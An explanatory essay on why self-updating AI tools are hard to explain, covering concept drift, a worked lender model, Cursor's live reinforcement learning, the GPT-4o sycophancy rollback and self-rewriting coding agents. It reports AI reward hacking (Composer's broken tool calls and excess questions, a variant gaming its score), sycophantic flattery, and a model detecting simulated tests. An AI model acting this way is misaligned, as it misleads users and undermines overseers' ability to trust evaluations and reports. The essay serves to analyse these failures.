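# Can developers explain a tool that updates itself? Self-updating systems and the limits of explaining automated decisions after the fact

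## What a self-updating tool is and what there is to explain

A self-updating tool is an automated system whose rule for making decisions changes during use, through a mostly automatic process. Examples include a bank's credit model that adjusts after every repaid or defaulted loan and a hospital's risk calculator that learns from each new patient. When such a tool refuses people a loan or puts them in a high-risk group, they often want to know why, and the law sometimes entitles them to a reason. Computer scientists call a reason produced after the decision a post-hoc explanation, and they have built many methods for producing one. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* that one popular family of these methods typically assumes a model that has finished training and no longer changes, but a self-updating tool keeps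 changing while it is in use.

A tool's decision rule is whatever turns its input into its output. In a credit model, the rule is a set of learned numbers called weights. The rule at a given moment is the tool's current state, and a saved copy of that state is a version (also called a checkpoint if the model is trained). Many tools in use are locked models, which give the same output for the same input until someone deliberately replaces them, apart from any randomness the designers built in. A self-updating tool may give a different output for the same input even if no one has deliberately replaced it. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, note that such a model could give two patients with identical characteristics different risk estimates merely because they came to the clinic on different dates.

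### Why models change after release

Locked models are easy to describe, but they go out of date. Jenkins and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a European formula for estimating the risks of heart surgery. Patients' outcomes improved so quickly that the formula soon stopped matching them, but its successor did not appear until 2012, about 13 years after the original.

The general name for this problem is concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, defines it as a change over time in the relation between the input data and the quantity to be predicted. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines it more broadly, as any change over time in P(X, y), the joint probability of the inputs X and the outcome y. P(X, y) is the product of P(X), how common each kind of case is, and P(y|X), how often each outcome follows in a case of that kind. Either can change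 without the other. If interest rates rise and borrowers with a given income and debt begin to default more often, P(y|X) has changed. Haug, Zürn and colleagues call this real drift, and it means that a rule that used to be right is now wrong. If the lender instead opens a branch in a poorer town, and applicants' average income falls but applicants with a given income and debt default as often as before, only P(X) has changed. This is virtual drift, and it does not change the best possible rule. A model that keeps learning from the new applicants may still change its rule, so a change in a tool's decisions does not prove that P(y|X) has changed.

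The causes can be ordinary. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, mentions a hospital replacing its record-keeping software, and a celebrity's diagnosis prompting many new patients to ask about the same rare disease. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, add changes in clinical management and data quality. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) extends the idea beyond change over time to data from different places or sensors.

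Updating is the usual remedy, and Hatherley distinguishes three kinds. In conventional updating, developers retrain the model when somebody happens to notice a fault or when the opportunity arises; they monitor little and gather new data as needed. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but each update is still a separate operation. In continuous updating, monitoring and retraining both go on all the time, and new data routinely flow back into the model, as when a company regularly retrains a language model on its users' reactions. Jenkins and colleagues use "dynamic" for what Hatherley calls continuous, while Tanner and colleagues use it for any repeated updating with new data, so describing a product as "dynamically updated" does not make clear how it is updated.

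Continuous updating also changes what a test can establish. Jenkins and colleagues observe that if the model changes with every new case, each version can be tested only on the next case. They propose validating the whole system instead of each version. The developer records every prediction, waits for the outcome, and tracks the running accuracy. A good record supports the claim that the procedure tends to produce good models. It is much weaker evidence that the version that refused a particular applicant was good, since that version may have made only one prediction before an update replaced it.

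### What changes, and who is in control

An update can alter more than a tool's weights. Some software agents edit their own program code. Others leave both code and weights alone and write notes or instructions into a stored memory, which they read before the next task. An engineer could then truthfully report that the underlying model is locked, even though the tool answers the same question differently from one week to the next. The three kinds of change also differ in how easy they are to read. A programmer can read an edit to code line by line, and anyone can read a note in plain English, but a change to the weights is a change to a list of numbers. Even with code or notes, the reader can't be sure how the change will affect later behaviour.

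The phrase "without human intervention" also needs care, because it can mean that nobody triggers an update, nobody approves it, or nobody can stop it. A drift alarm may start a retraining run at night with nobody present, while an engineer must still sign off the new version before it reaches customers. Or an engineer may start the run by hand and let a script release whatever passes a test. A manager who has never approved an update may still be able to halt all updates and restore last month's version, but only if somebody kept that version and somebody notices the trouble. Jenkins and colleagues envisage a system that could itself decide when and how to update. They call for someone to assign responsibility for any actions that follow, but don't say who would approve or halt a change.

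A tool can be self-updating even if a person approves every change. An automated process still writes the new rule, and that is what matters for explanation. The person who approves the rule did not choose its numbers and may know only that they passed the checks.

### One lender, one update

A very small model shows what a developer can say. A lender computes a score

z = income − 1.5 × debt − 1

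with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if z is at least 0. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000 has income 3 and debt 2. The score is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, and the lender refuses.

The model is a logistic regression, which means that it converts the score into an estimated probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 corresponds to an even chance. When a loan ends, the lender's software compares p with the outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the estimate less wrong:

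new weight = old weight − 0.01 × (p − y) × input

This is one step of gradient descent, the standard way to train such models. The factor 0.01 is the step size, and the constant always has an input of 1.

Now a borrower with income 5 and debt 1 defaults. The model had scored this borrower at 5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a repayment probability of about 0.924. Since y is 0, the error p − y is also about 0.924, and the step is as follows.

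| | Before | Amount subtracted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on income | 1 | 0.01 × 0.924 × 5 ≈ 0.046 | 0.954 |
| Weight on debt | −1.5 | 0.01 × 0.924 × 1 ≈ 0.009 | −1.509 |
| Constant | −1 | 0.01 × 0.924 × 1 ≈ 0.009 | −1.009 |

The refused applicant's score drops from −1 to about −1.17. Another applicant, with income 4 and debt 2, had a score of exactly 0 and would have got the loan, but the step lowers the score to about −0.21, so the lender refuses. Neither applicant is connected to the borrower who defaulted.

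A customer, a judge or a regulator could put four different questions to this lender's developer:

1. By what procedure does the tool update itself?
2. What is its current state?
3. What changed between two versions, and why do they answer differently?
4. Why did this applicant receive this decision?

Here the developer can answer all four questions. The update procedure is the formula above, and the current state is 0.954, −1.509 and −1.009. The change between the versions is found by subtraction, and one defaulted loan caused it. The developer can explain the single decision by putting the applicant's figures into the rule, but it must be the rule that was in force on the day. Haug, Zürn and colleagues trained a logistic regression step by step on artificial data and found that explanations of its outputs could become invalid after a single update. They add that recomputing every past explanation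 at every step would usually be infeasible at the scale of real data streams.

Yet a developer who prints all three numbers has not justified them. The weight on debt moved from −1.5 to −1.509 because the update spreads the correction over every input in proportion to its size, and the defaulter had a little debt. No one at the lender concluded that debt had become more dangerous. The earlier value of −1.5 was itself the result of earlier loans, each of which changed the weights slightly from where the previous one had left them. The justification of the current state, so far as it has one, is the starting point together with the whole sequence of updates.

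The order in which the software processes loans also matters. Suppose a second borrower, with income 2 and debt 1, repays in full. If the software processes the default first and the repayment second, the weight on income ends at about 0.9668. In the reverse order, it ends at about 0.9660, because the size of each correction depends on the weights at the time. The difference is trivial in this model, but Hatherley reports that in large neural networks, changing the order of the training data can produce a substantially different final model.

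A developer who wants to reconstruct the sequence must have kept it. Jenkins and colleagues list not having to store the data as one advantage of a fully continuous system, but the missing data is a serious loss for anyone who later has to account for the weights.

### What experts cannot see

Philosophers call a system opaque when people cannot understand important facts about it from the information available to them. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. A firm may keep its rule secret, the audience may lack the technical skill to read it, or the model's type and scale may prevent even a skilled reader with full access from following it. The distinction matters in practice because a court can order a secretive lender to disclose its formula, and an expert witness can explain logistic regression to a judge, but neither measure helps when experts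 cannot follow the model themselves.

Hatherley divides this last predicament into three kinds, taking the first two definitions from Søgaard and adding the third himself. Training opacity occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. Inference opacity occurs when they cannot say why, in general, the model gives output y for input x. Update opacity occurs when they cannot say why the current version gives y for x when a previous version gave a different output for the same x. He classes update opacity as a subtype of inference opacity that concerns the relation between versions rather than one version at one time.

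The three kinds of opacity can occur separately. The lender's model has no inference opacity, but if the lender deletes its loan histories, the model's training becomes opaque, however few weights the model has. Update opacity is most obvious to a regular user. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, before and after an update, and receives two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot simply trust the newer one, because new training data sometimes make a model less accurate. Similar patients can also receive different diagnoses on the same day if two hospitals update their copies of the model separately on local data. There is then no single current version of the model to explain.

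Hatherley argues that a post-hoc explanation would not help the doctor with update opacity, because it describes only how the current version reaches its outputs. This seems a little too strong, since a developer who has kept both versions can explain the same case under each and compare the results. But the comparison may show that income now counts for less without showing why, and each explanation may be only an approximation. Hatherley expects this second weakness to persist in methods designed to explain changes between versions.

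A fair objection is that human experts are no better. Doctors change their minds, and clinical guidelines change without most doctors knowing why. Hatherley replies that an expert can answer questions about the change, that small updates can alter a model's behaviour far more abruptly than new knowledge alters a person's, and that one model may influence millions of decisions at once. The first reply is the weakest, because people are often confidently mistaken about their own reasons. The point about scale is harder to dismiss, because a doctor's change of mind affects that doctor's patients, while an update to a shared model affects everyone it assesses from then on.

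The developer of a model with billions of weights, such as a large language model, can still state the update procedure in a few lines and print the current state. Reading the weights at one per second would take almost 32 years per billion, but the main obstacle is that an individual weight usually has no plain meaning, and its effect on an output depends on a great many others. In the lender's model, by contrast, the number 0.954 is the amount each £10,000 of income adds to an applicant's score, whatever the other two numbers are. A single update to a large network may shift most of its weights by minute amounts. The developer could subtract the old weights from the new, as with the lender's model, and get a complete list of billions of changes, but still not be able to tell from it which applicants the new version would refuse.

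## Cursor and ChatGPT, retrained on their users' reactions

The lender had to wait for a loan to end before it could correct its weights. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, gets corrections within seconds or hours, because users accept, reject or complain about what the models produce. Cursor's developer retrains two of the models on these reactions many times a day. OpenAI also trains its chatbot ChatGPT on users' reactions, but engineers assemble each update by hand and people decide whether to release it. If the developers of both products struggle to explain what their models have learned, automation can't be the whole reason.

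### Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next in a file. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025). Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day. Most other companies, according to the post, train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, and release a named model every few months.

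Cursor wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions. When nobody could know what the programmer would do next, the editor should display nothing. A separate filter can do this. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, filtered its suggestions with a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the lender's. Its 11 inputs included the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. An engineer could explain a missing suggestion by printing the score and the 11 weighted inputs. Cursor chose instead to train the Tab model itself to stop producing poor suggestions, because that model already had a much richer representation of the code. The choice was sensible, but it put the decision to show nothing inside a neural network, which would make the decision harder to explain even if the network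 never changed again.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, software gives each action a number called a reward, and the training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

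0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above 0 exactly when p is above 0.25. Since showing nothing earns 0, a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Any other threshold t works the same way, with a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

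To raise the average reward, the software must know which way to move the weights. Researchers call a model like Tab a policy: in each situation s (here, the state of the user's code), it gives each possible action a a probability π(a | s, θ), where θ stands for all the weights. Write R(s, a) for the reward and J(θ) for its average. A result called the policy gradient theorem says that

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

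Here ∇ means the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change, and E means the average over situations and the actions that the model takes in them. For each suggestion shown to a user, the software calculates which small change in the weights would have made that suggestion more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. Acceptance therefore moves the weights towards producing such suggestions, and rejection moves them a third as far in the opposite direction. The logarithm prevents actions that the model already favours from getting extra credit merely because the model takes them more often.

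In a toy version, a single number θ controls how often the model shows a certain kind of suggestion. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the same curve as the lender's. At θ = 0 this probability is one half, and the gradient of its logarithm is also one half. With a step size of 0.1, an acceptance adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.0375 to θ, and a rejection subtracts 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so three rejections cancel one acceptance. If users accept more than one in four of these suggestions, θ rises and the suggestion appears more often. If they accept fewer, it gradually disappears. This 25% threshold follows from the ratio of the two rewards, and the software never calculates or stores it.

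The formula holds only for actions that the current version took. Once the weights change, the old records come from a model that is no longer in service, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh ones. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 versions a day and, if traffic is steady, about 25 to 33 million requests per version. The method therefore requires rapid turnover of versions, which could become much faster, according to the post.

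The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people did the same amount of coding, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected.

The post says the model presumably decides whether to drop a suggestion using a learned internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether that chance exceeds 25%, "but we leave that up to the optimizer", the software that carries out the updates. A programmer who wonders why Tab offered nothing on a particular line can learn the reward and the update rule from Cursor, but won't get a reason specific to that line.

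### Composer, with a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A programmer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training, a continuation of the general training on text and code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor does most of this learning in simulated coding environments. Engineers can imitate a computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to imitate the person who uses it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, explain how Cursor adapted the Tab method to close this gap. One cycle runs as follows:

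1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from these interactions.
2. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards.
3. The software calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new version.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
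5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. To measure the benefit, Cursor ran an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code more often (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%), and the delay before a reply fell (−10.3%). The largest figure measures speed rather than code quality, and it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller ones are because the post gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error.

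Live reactions can only adjust a model that is already good. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, points out that people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies part of the computing infrastructure, adds that a simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while a live user provides only one attempt. Most of what Composer does therefore comes from earlier training, some of it done by the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, whose model Kimi 2.5 was the starting point for Composer 2. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor left this out of its announcement and users discovered it. It also quotes a Cursor vice-president who put the base model's share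 of the total computing effort at about a quarter. Cursor therefore could not give a full history of Composer's weights even if it had kept all its own records.

### Reward hacking with real users

A model is reward hacking if it earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from the live training of Composer.

The first involved the tools that Composer calls, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally threw away every example with an invalid tool call, so these calls never earned a negative reward. On tasks where Composer would probably fail, a broken call was therefore worth more than a real attempt, and the training encouraged broken calls on just those tasks. Tab is meant to do nothing in difficult cases, for a reward of 0, and Cursor had accidentally given Composer the same way out. The post doesn't say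 how anyone noticed. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other case was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward over code it had not written. The training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor does want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward formula, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer had already asked. The engineers saw in their monitoring that the rate of editing was falling, and they changed the reward until the rate stabilised. The post does not specify the change.

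Both explanations are about incentives, and they convincingly explain a trend but not single replies. If Composer answered a request with a question during those weeks, the request may have been ambiguous or the edit merely risky, and the user can't tell which from the reward function. The post says that Composer "figured out" the trick with broken calls and used it deliberately, but it reports evidence only that the reward favoured the behaviour and that the behaviour appeared.

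Cursor argues that live training also makes reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users who want to get something done will object, which makes every hack a kind of bug report. Cursor adds that this works only if the reward truly captures what users want. Programmers will certainly object to a broken tool call, but it is less clear that people object to a hack they enjoy.

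Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a similar experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model, P[Love], to predict the probability of a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted probability of a heart, giving that last reward a different weight in each version. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

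| Weight on P[Love] | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no apparent reason, turn after turn. In this case the researchers could find the cause: people often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The researchers found the problem by reading the replies. Users hadn't reported it, and they clicked the heart more often than before.

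Using a program that measures sentiment and their own reading, Han and colleagues found that the model's tone had become more positive, but they say this approach is too coarse for subtler changes and does not scale. They also point out that users define this reward, whereas researchers define most others. This affects what a developer can report. The simplified Tab reward fits on one line, while P[Love] is a neural network built on a language model with about eight billion weights. The developers can state what P[Love] predicts but cannot say in general why it scores one reply above another, so even the goal of the training is hard to explain.

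### What Cursor can report

Cursor can describe its update procedure in detail, along with the schedule, the test results and the average behaviour of each version. It also computes exactly which weights change from one version to the next and by how much, though it does this to speed up transfers rather than to explain the updates. Dzhulgakov says on Sequoia Capital's podcast that a copy of Composer's weights takes up about a terabyte, which is slow to send around the world after every training step. Only some of the weights change at each step, so the engineers send just the differences, which may be 20 times smaller than the full copy (roughly 50 gigabytes on his figures), and rebuild the new version bit for bit at the other end. Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology. Yet the engineers learned from counting edits, not from these differences, that Composer was asking too many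 questions.

Some of the remaining gaps exist because Cursor keeps information secret. When the interviewer asked about Composer's reward, Cassano declined to say anything, so the public knows only its general idea and the two flaws that Cursor chose to describe. A court could order Cursor to disclose the formula, as it could with a secretive lender, but it couldn't obtain the reason for a single suggestion, because Cursor doesn't have that reason itself.

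Cursor also cannot trace a decision back to particular users. The live signal is so noisy that the update needs very large batches to make progress, so each user's reaction is averaged with many others. Long sessions add a problem that Cassano calls credit assignment. Cursor cannot tell from a good or bad verdict at the end which of the many steps were responsible for it.

Even reproducing an old decision may take more than a saved copy of the weights. Computers round off the numbers they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. As a result, the same version of a model can assign different probabilities to the same text when run on different software. These differences can grow in Composer 2, because the model sends each token through a small selection of its sub-networks (8 out of 384, in Dzhulgakov's example) and a rounding error can change the selection. The engineers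 work around this during training by recording which sub-networks the model used. Reconstructing a disputed output months later might require a similar record.

The tests before each release of Composer are a real safeguard, although the post doesn't say whether a person looks at the results, and the post about Tab mentions no such tests between rounds. The tests' value depends on whether the model behaves the same way in them as it does in use. Cassano says that it sometimes doesn't, because it can detect signs that an environment is simulated. The Indian Express reports that when Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it also warned of more reward hacking on its synthetic training tasks, which it had diagnosed with automated monitoring tools. All these accounts come from Cursor or its supplier. Cursor has published neither the reward nor the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check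 how common either hack was or whether there were others.

### A ChatGPT update that people approved

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

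OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates GPT-4o, which was not a self-updating tool in Cursor's sense. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year. For each update, engineers try out many small changes to the training separately, combine the promising ones and test the result. The training starts with a general model, continues with examples of ideal answers, and ends with reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, partly by adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

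OpenAI's prepared test sets for the new version, including those for behaviour, "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

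*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, gives an independent account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company called the version HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its own post that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts may be compatible if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports, but by the newspaper's account the people in charge had a much clearer warning than "slightly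 off" suggests.

### How firm is OpenAI's explanation?

OpenAI gave its explanation in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the withdrawal, says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had called it "relatively thin", and Willison (2025) welcomed the longer post of 2 May, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second post gives more detail about the process but is more cautious about the cause. OpenAI describes its assessment as early. It says that each of the changes "may have played a part", and it believes that together they weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that the thumbs signal "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

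A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 1 from the main reward and 0.2 from the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight w, the totals are 1 + 0.2w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.57. A change that is harmless alone can push the total past this point when combined with others. The example makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. To do that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and so on, and measure the flattery each time. The post reports no such experiment.

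The employees who spoke to the *Times* sounded more certain. After the withdrawal, several teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. If so, the April changes can explain why the flattery got worse, but not where it came from.

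Research on other models points to the same distinction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a formal mechanism by which training on people's preferences leads a model to favour agreement over accuracy, and cites OpenAI's report as consistent with it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question how much training on preferences contributes to sycophancy. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose makers had published the intermediate versions. Before training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. This training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

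Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think that researchers disagree partly because they have measured different things. In 13 versions of open models, they found that even models with only general training deferred to a wrong claim in the question, and deferred more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models mostly did not drop a correct answer because the user objected, but every model with later training did. None of these studies tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI's thumbs signal may have had a stronger effect than the preference data in the open models. Still, even with time to examine every stage and access to most of the training data, these researchers have not settled where sycophancy comes from, so OpenAI is unlikely to have settled it in a week.

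### A clearer case: the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a firmer answer, from a later investigation into a harmless habit. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, usually in a metaphor. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and did not think it alarming. When it looked again after the release of GPT-5.4, it found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT received 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

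The engineers then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained the habit in conversations that used the Nerdy personality, but not in others. The engineers therefore tracked mentions in both during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's outputs had also gone back into later training data, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun.

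This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for the flattery, because it singles out one reward and shows that it favoured the behaviour on otherwise equal tasks. The engineers had two advantages that most investigations would lack. They could count mentions of goblins by computer, whereas identifying flattery takes judgement, and they still had outputs from the training to check against each separate reward. Even so, about four months passed between the first clear sighting and the remedy.

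### Automation or learning?

People chose what went into the April update, read its answers before the release and made the final decision, yet afterwards they could offer only a cautious guess about why it flattered users. Learning alone is enough to make a system's behaviour this hard to explain. The developers of ChatGPT and Tab chose the rewards, training found weights that earned them, and neither group could read the resulting rule in the weights. A person who approves each version can at least refuse to release one that feels wrong, as OpenAI now says it should have done.

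An automated loop may be easier to investigate in one respect. OpenAI combined several changes in a single release and could not easily separate their effects. If Composer's engineers leave the reward alone, the only thing that changes between two consecutive versions is a few hours of new user data, so they know where to start looking if the behaviour changes suddenly. But Composer's editing declined gradually, so the decline can't be traced to a single version.

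Automation mainly reduces the time developers have to catch a fault. OpenAI needed two days after the full release to recognise that the April update was a mistake. At one version every five hours, Composer could go through nine more versions in those two days, and well over 500 in the four months that the goblin problem took, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Automation also makes it harder to return to a sound version. OpenAI had an obvious earlier version to restore, and even that one turned out to be sycophantic. If a fault has grown slowly over hundreds of versions, the developer must first decide how far back to go.

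## Coding agents that rewrite their own program

Cursor can list every weight that an update changes, but its engineers can learn almost nothing from the list about how the model will behave. Some coding agents instead keep their language model's weights fixed and edit the ordinary source code of the program around it. If self-updating tools are hard to explain mainly because nobody can read their weights, these agents should be much easier to explain.

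The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The proof would justify each update. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. For instance, a new testing tool that sounds useful may confuse a coding agent if its language model's training did not prepare it for such a tool. They therefore replaced the proof with a test and, borrowing an idea from Darwin, kept many variants at once.

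### One round of self-modification

Each agent consists of a Python program and a language model that the program calls. In the main experiment, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the company Anthropic. The program gives the model its instructions and its tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting a whole file. A round then went as follows:

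1. The software picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task the parent had failed, and wrote a proposal for one general improvement.
3. The parent carried out the proposal on its own code, which produced a new agent, its child.
4. The software tested the child on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. It began with 10 tasks and added 50 more if the child could still edit code. It added another 140 if the child had solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.
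5. If the child ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The researchers monitored the experiment, but nobody approved the individual changes.

The rule for choosing parents deliberately gives weaker agents a chance. If an agent has solved a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

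An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the software is almost three times as likely to pick it.

### The scores

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but part of that higher score is probably luck, because the search selects whichever agent happens to do well on those tasks. The SWE-bench score may be too high for the same reason.

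Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, and so never benefited from its own improvements, the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. The archive mattered more. Only 51.3% of the children in the full SWE-bench run could still do basic code editing. Without an archive, a change that made the agent worse but left this ability intact stayed in place, and every later change had to build on it.

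A score of 50% is no longer remarkable, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that language models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. The experiment is still useful here because it left such a complete record.

### What the ancestry explains

Every agent in the archive except the first has one parent, so a developer can start from the best agent and trace every change that led to it. Each change comes with its proposal, the edited lines, and the scores before and after. One important edit, which produced agent 24, removed the command for overwriting a whole file and added one that replaces a given piece of text, with an error message if the text is missing or occurs more than once. The edit also added tests for these cases. A programmer can understand the new command in a few minutes, and many later agents descend from agent 24.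 At two steps in the best agent's ancestry, in rounds 4 and 56, the score fell below the parent's before a descendant overtook them all. In a separate experiment, one variant gamed its scoring measure, and the researchers could identify the edit responsible.

The developer can state the update procedure, print the current program, list the differences between two versions and restore any earlier one, which is far more than Cursor can offer for Composer. It is harder to explain why two versions perform differently. o1 gives a reason for each edit it proposes, but the reason is a guess based on one failed task, written before anyone had tested the edit. The scores are also noisy, because the language model can answer differently each time. For an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 percentage points, so a score slightly above its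 parent's is weak evidence that the agent is better.

A developer could remove the edits one at a time and repeat the tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. If ten edits separated the best agent from the first, these tests would cost about $3,500. But an edit that seems useless alone may be essential to a later one, and testing all 1,024 combinations would cost over $350,000.

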